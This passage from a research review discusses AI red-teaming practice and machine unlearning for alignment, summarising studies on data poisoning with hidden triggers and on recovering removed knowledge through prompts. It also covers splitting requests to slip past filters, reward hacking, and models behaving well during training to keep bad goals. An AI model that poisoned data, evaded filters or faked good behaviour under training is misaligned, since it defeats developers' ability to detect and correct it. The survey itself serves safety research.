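Gillespie and colleagues at Microsoft Research are more interested in the people who do the testing. They compare red-teaming with content moderation on social media, where companies first relied on their own engineers' sense of what was offensive. Those engineers often underestimated the harms to women and minorities. AI companies rarely explain how they decide what counts as harmful, and they too may miss harms that their testers have never faced.

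Labour conditions also affect the results. Employees may be unable to refuse an assignment or speak publicly about what they find. Outside experts sometimes receive product credits or prestige instead of money. Companies increasingly send the work to contractors, often overseas, whose working conditions are harder to trace. Testers may spend their days reading violent or abusive text, and Gillespie and colleagues warn that the industry could repeat its neglect of content moderators' mental health.

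Majumdar and colleagues mainly criticise AI red teams for testing a finished model, whereas military red teams questioned a plan before anyone carried it out. They therefore propose that red teams follow an AI system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the team might ask whether the problem needs AI at all. Later it would examine both the model and how users, software and the organisation interact.

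Testing the whole system would catch problems that testing the model alone can't, such as a chatbot that fetches private files from a connected database. But if red-teaming includes every critical question about a project, it becomes hard to distinguish from ordinary risk management, and readers learn even less from a company's claim to have done it.

### The case for a broad practice

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has criticised the opposite tendency, to reduce red-teaming to writing hostile prompts. It considers writing such prompts closer to stress testing than to security red-teaming, and notes that the narrower definition leaves out AI systems that don't take instructions in ordinary language. Yet a strict security definition would exclude much of the work that has exposed bias and other harms to the public.

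Feffer and colleagues accept red-teaming as a "big-tent idea" that can cover many kinds of evaluation. Open-ended testing is useful because nobody can list every failure in advance, and it found something new in all six of their case studies. Digital Government Hub's *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* describes a report that goes further by calling for public participation, partly to correct imbalances of power between companies and the people their systems affect.

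This defence is strongest when the purpose is discovery. A volunteer who finds one serious failure has shown that the failure exists, whatever the sampling method. A broad exercise is much weaker for assurance, because a thousand people looking for different things may not have looked hard for any one of them. A company can use volunteers to discover problems and then commission a narrower test to find out how common or dangerous they are.

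### Definitions in 2026

Standards bodies have not yet settled what red-teaming means. ISO/IEC has been developing an international specification on red-teaming, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, since April 2025. It is meant to provide definitions, ways to identify risks and methods for running an assessment. A proposed companion, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, treats red-teaming as one method of assessing the quality of text-generating systems, and counts safety as part of quality.

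*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a US NIST draft from November, offers a common vocabulary for attacks on AI. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life when they occur. Red teams could use these categories to state the threat models in their reports.

In October, the security group OWASP published a more practical guide, the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), which sets out eight phases, from planning and reconnaissance to reporting and repair. The manual includes several of the stages that Sinha and colleagues found missing from AI papers, and applies them to safety as well as security.

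Microsoft also combines the two. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes its External Red Team Alliance, which works with universities, independent researchers and regional experts to find emerging risks and improve security testing. Including people from more regions could help with the narrow range of values that worries Gillespie and colleagues, but it doesn't by itself determine what a team must test or what result would be bad enough to delay a release.

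## Confusions and blind spots for alignment

Some alignment researchers hope to use unlearning to remove faults that are much harder to list than one person's records. Barez and colleagues' survey of unlearning for AI safety includes three such targets: cheating during training, values that conflict with people's preferences, and a model's knowledge of its own situation. Most available methods come from research on deletion, where the forget set specifies exactly what to remove. Experiments have confirmed some of the problems this mismatch causes. Others are supported only by arguments so far, though some of those arguments are good.

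### Faults without a forget set

Developers often train a model by scoring its answers and reinforcing the ones that score well. The model can learn to raise its score without doing the task any better, which researchers call "reward hacking". For example, people comparing two answers tend to prefer the longer one, so models trained on their choices often become wordy.

The forget set for wordiness is hard to define. Deleting every long answer would remove many that needed to be long, and the fault comes from a pattern across thousands of comparisons, each of which may be right on its own. The common remedies that Barez and colleagues list mostly change the training instead, for example by stopping it early or separating length from quality in the scoring.

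They are most doubtful that unlearning can change a model's values. They argue that values emerge from all of a model's knowledge and abilities together, so removing selected knowledge can't reliably change them. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and some evidence is more encouraging. Triantafillou and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Zhang and colleagues that unlearning can spread from one kind of harm to another. A model that unlearns the steps for theft may also stop giving the steps for making a bomb, perhaps because harmful answers are related. A few examples may therefore be enough to weaken a general tendency to answer harmful requests, although such a tendency is much narrower than a value.

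Barez and colleagues are more hopeful about unlearning situational knowledge, which includes what a model knows about its creators, its training and how people use it. A model with bad goals could use this knowledge to exploit known biases in the people who rate its answers, or to behave well during training so that nobody changes its goals. Unlearning might prevent this. Developers might also use it as a diagnostic test, by removing the knowledge and checking whether the model behaves worse once it can no longer tell when good behaviour is to its advantage.

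The diagnostic test works only if unlearning actually removes the knowledge. A model that merely stopped answering questions about its training might still use what it knew, and developers would then trust its good behaviour more than they should. The model could also relearn about its situation from its instructions or a web search. These worries are plausible, and Barez and colleagues present the idea as a possibility for new methods, without testing it.

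### When developers find only some of the bad data

The experiments closest to removing an unwanted behaviour come from research on sabotaged data. Cao and Yang wanted to use unlearning to repair sabotaged malware detectors, but Bourtoule and colleagues set that use aside, and many later methods were designed to meet deletion requests with less computation. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) returned to the repair problem and assumed, more realistically, that a company checking a random sample of its training data will find only some of the bad examples.

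In their main experiment, they used a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. They added a small white patch to 500 of them and labelled them all as the same category, so that the model would learn to choose that category for any photograph with the patch. They then gave each unlearning method between 10% and 100% of these 500 photographs as its forget set.

Retraining without the known sabotaged photographs made no difference until the developer had found at least 80% of all the sabotaged ones. Even at 80%, the 100 that remain are enough to teach the new model the same rule, so Goel and colleagues reject retraining as the gold standard for removing sabotage. Retraining does give the right result for a deletion request, where the difficulty is the amount of computation it takes. After sabotage, the developer also has to infer what the undiscovered examples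 have in common, and more computation doesn't guarantee that they can.

One method, selective synaptic dampening, did work when given only 10% of the sabotaged photographs. It shrinks the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the rest of the data. But it reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs by about nine percentage points. It also failed completely in a second experiment, where Goel and colleagues swapped the labels on half the cats and half the dogs. They found that a few weights were extremely important for recognising the patch, while the confusion between cats and dogs was spread more evenly across the network.

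In *Potion*, Schoepf (2024) refined this method for sabotage with a hidden trigger and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) tested why a method that works on one kind of bad data fails on another. They varied the share of bad examples that the developer had found and the regularity of the fault. Regularity is low for random labelling mistakes, which share no pattern, and high for a white patch that always leads to the same wrong label.

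Regularity matters because a model can relearn a regular fault from a few leftover examples and apply it everywhere, while a leftover random mistake mostly affects one photograph. Their own method, REM, tries to collect the leftover fault in a part of the network that they can throw away:

1. They add new, untrained neurons to the network.
2. They train the original part of the network to stop giving the wrong labels on the known bad examples. This also damages its other abilities.
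3. They repair the damage by training on all the data, including the undiscovered bad examples. The known bad examples share one route through the new neurons, which encourages the network to store the fault there.
4. They delete the new neurons.

The table gives average results for 1,000 bad photographs, across three kinds of fault and ten discovery rates from 10% to 100%:

| Treatment | Right answers on the bad photographs | Right answers on ordinary test photographs |
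|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Retraining without the known bad photographs | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% |
| Reverse training | 64.0% | 87.0% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

Potion does badly here because the average includes faults it wasn't designed to handle. REM shows that a developer without a complete list can do much better than retraining.

How far this carries over to alignment is uncertain. If a model had learned to deceive people from many scattered documents, the deception would presumably follow a regular pattern, and the developer might have found very few of those documents. Retraining does worst under these conditions. The biosecurity agency that found ten of 1,000 virology papers had a discovery rate of 1%, well below any in these experiments. Researchers also have no correct labels against which to check a model's values, as they do for the photographs.

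### When developers have the full list

Unlearning can fail even when the list of sabotaged examples is complete. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods, giving them every sabotaged example and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. None removed the effects of every attack.

One attack was meant to make an image classifier worse at everything, and another to make it mislabel particular photographs. A third altered film reviews containing a chosen word, such as "Disney", so that a small language model would give a fixed wrong answer whenever the word appeared.

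The results depended heavily on the attack. The harshest version of the first attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Further training on clean data raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% of a retrained model. The same method typically failed to stop the classifier from mislabelling the chosen photographs. Reverse training reduced accuracy to 10% in the first attack, the same as guessing, but did better against some of the others.

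Pawelczyk and colleagues also designed a harmless form of sabotage to test unlearning. They added faint random noise to 1.5% of the training images and recorded the noise. After unlearning, they measured which small changes to each clean image would affect the model's answer most, and compared these with the recorded noise. If the model has forgotten the noisy images, the two should match no better than chance.

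Most methods passed a standard membership inference test but failed the noise test. An auditor who relied on the standard test would have concluded that the data's influence was gone. The noise test also needs only one trained model, whereas the stronger membership tests can require hundreds.

The researchers suggest two reasons why sabotage is so persistent. It moves the weights further than ordinary examples do, so undoing it takes more training steps than the budget allows. It also seems to move them in directions that clean data hardly affects, so training on clean data doesn't move them back. They checked both explanations only in simple models, and deep networks may behave differently.

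These results are the clearest documented failure in this area. Researchers had often cited repairing sabotaged models as a use for unlearning, but popular methods could not do it reliably even with a perfect list and a clearly defined fault. An alignment researcher trying to remove a vaguer fault would usually lack such a list too.

### Abilities that outlast their source

A model can stop reproducing its training examples but keep the ability it learned from them. Yoon and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained without permission on a competitor's mathematical solutions. Suppose the model solves 60% of a set of new problems, but would have solved only 40% without those solutions. If the company trains it to refuse every question in the competitor's data, it will appear to have forgotten the data perfectly when tested on those questions, yet it will still solve 60% of the new problems.

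In most unlearning papers, a high mathematics score after unlearning counts as a good result because it shows that the method did no damage. When the model is tested on new problems, as Yoon and colleagues recommend, a score above 40% is instead evidence that the method failed.

The mathematics example is hypothetical, but Yoon and colleagues class sabotage as the same kind of effect. The attacker wants the altered film reviews to teach the model a new behaviour that appears on other reviews, not to be memorised. Experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues show how well such behaviour can survive unlearning.

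Alignment researchers often want to remove one thing a model learned from its data and keep the rest, so the deletion standard is a poor guide for them. Suppose a model learned to cheat on programming tests from records that also made it a better programmer. Under the deletion standard, it should lose both the cheating and the extra skill, because a model retrained without the records would have neither. A developer who wants to remove only the cheating needs another definition of success and a way to separate two things the model learned from the same examples.

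### Knowledge that a model can rebuild

The deletion standard covers what a model learned in training, but not what a user tells it afterwards. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) call bringing back removed knowledge through the prompt "ununlearning". They exclude privacy from their argument and consider only developers who want to stop a model from doing something.

Their simplest example uses animals. A model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. The developer makes it forget tigers completely. The model still knows about cats, size and stripes, so a user can define a tiger in one sentence and the model can reason about tigers again. The developer could prevent this by removing stripes as well, but then the model would no longer understand zebras.

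In the harmful version, the developer removes every use of the word "bomb" from the training data, so the model doesn't know what a bomb is. A user then describes a substance with the right properties under another name. If the model knows enough chemistry to answer high-school essay questions, and reasons well enough, it may be able to work out a recipe. Since a model that never saw the word can do this, Shumailov and colleagues conclude that even exact unlearning can't prevent it.

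They present this as an argument and report no experiments. The bomb example also makes unlearning look weaker than it has to be, because a developer would remove detailed knowledge of explosives as well as the word. The problem is less serious the more the user has to supply. A one-sentence definition is easy to write, but a user who needs a specialist paper must first find it and recognise its importance. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use a supplied passage, but that doesn't show that a model can derive dangerous knowledge from a school course.

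Barez and colleagues worry that a model might recover unlearned abilities without such help. A model that has unlearned how to attack computers might rebuild the method from basic programming concepts, and one that has unlearned a particular chemical process might find another route to the same product. They warn that the new route might be harder to detect. Such recovery seems more likely as models get better at reasoning, but Barez and colleagues do not measure how often it happens.

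Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need filters, but filters have limits too. A user can split a forbidden request into parts that each look harmless, and whether a question is dangerous can depend on what someone asked earlier. Refusals can also help an attacker, because if a model refuses to explain one recipe but explains others, the attacker learns which one is worth looking for.

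Unlearning also can't distinguish between users, so Li and colleagues proposed keeping the original model for approved users. Barez and colleagues likewise think dual-use subjects need controls that consider context. Part of the problem is therefore deciding who may have access, which deletion research never had to consider.

### Side effects on other safeguards

A model may need dangerous knowledge to behave safely. Barez and colleagues point out that a model left without knowledge of security flaws might write code that contains them. Similarly, a model that can no longer produce harmful content might become worse at distinguishing it from harmless content on a related subject, such as a news report about an attack.

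Results from other studies make this plausible. RMU removed much of one model's general knowledge of computer security, which careful programmers use, though Li and colleagues didn't measure whether the code the model wrote became less secure. Rathi and Radford's document-filtered models had trouble learning which questions to refuse, but filtering training data is different from unlearning, so this evidence is indirect.

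Barez and colleagues add that safeguards may interfere with one another. Besides the kind of cumulative damage that MUSE found over successive requests, they suggest that repeated cycles of unlearning and retraining might make a model resistant to later changes. That would make it harder for developers to correct the model's behaviour, which is a serious concern for alignment. They don't test this, so it should carry much less weight than the measured losses.

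Unlearning could make a model worse at recognising dangerous requests while leaving its general knowledge intact. Researchers could check for this by running the model's full set of safety tests before and after unlearning, including tests on subjects that seem unrelated. Unlearning papers usually test general knowledge instead, which could miss the problem.

### What alignment gained

Deletion research also gave alignment researchers a useful reference, the model that never saw certain data. This reference is useful even when retraining fails as a repair. Goel and colleagues could not repair their models by retraining without the known bad photographs, but they could measure other repairs against a model retrained without any of the bad photographs. They could build that model because they had created the sabotage themselves. It let them measure how much of the sabotage has to be found before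 a method reaches, say, 90% of that model's accuracy. Researchers can do the same with any fault they plant, but it is much harder with a fault that arose by itself.

Adversarial testing is another gain. Privacy researchers already assumed that someone would try to recover deleted data, and safety researchers added jailbreaks and further training to the attacks. Privacy researchers have since adopted some of these tests. Yoon and colleagues, for example, recommend further training to check whether deletion has worked. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) considers cases where only some of the bad data is known and repeats the point that retraining is not the gold standard there.

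### Who works with whom

The loose term "unlearning" has also brought together people from different fields. Bogen and colleagues state that their paper needed expertise in machine learning, law and policy, and that they organised a team with experts in each. Five of the nine people who wrote *UnUnlearning* were also on that team, including Nicolas Papernot, one of the designers of SISA.

There are similar links to alignment. Ameya Prabhu, Philip Torr and Amartya Sanyal worked with Goel on the sabotage experiments and with Barez on the safety survey. Goel received funding through a training programme for alignment researchers. Researchers at Google and elsewhere, including one at the safety research organisation FAR AI, proposed separating "untraining" from "unlearning". A 2024 workshop on generative AI and law selected the sabotage tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues for a spotlight presentation,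 although those tests did not concern copyright.

These examples show that the communities overlap, but not how much. A few well-connected people could account for most of the links while other researchers read only their own community's papers. Counting shared authors and citations across the whole field would measure the overlap better, especially alongside a check of whether papers that cite another community's work use more suitable tests.

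### Did the shared word cause the errors?

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that a shared name creates false expectations, because people assume that a method for deleting examples will also remove a behaviour. They illustrate this with experiments by Goel and colleagues, which show that the methods don't transfer well, but not that the name misled anyone. Goel and colleagues explained at length how their problem differed from privacy deletion, and tested the existing methods to see whether they would work anyway.

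Triantafillou and colleagues also discuss a 2025 study by Li and colleagues (a different group from the one that created WMDP). The study found that reverse training and negative preference optimisation stop a model from giving the exact answer it was trained to forget, but that the model may give the same information in other words. Triantafillou and colleagues ask whether this is a failure. It is if the goal was to remove the information, but perhaps not if the goal was only to undo training on one sentence. The experiment and its finding are sound, but the result is harder to interpret because both goals are called "unlearning".

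Confusion over the word could also explain the mismatched tests that Yoon and colleagues found in papers claiming deletion, but so could the expense of retraining a large model, since counting wrong answers is much easier. A researcher who understood the difference might still use the easier test, and would probably do so whatever unlearning was called.

None of these papers directly shows that the shared vocabulary caused a particular error in alignment research. Direct evidence might be a record that a safety team chose a deletion method because of its name, followed by a test showing that the behaviour the team had reported as gone was still there. Weaker evidence would be a finding that researchers choose better tests once they adopt the narrower terms, although more careful researchers may also be the first to adopt them.
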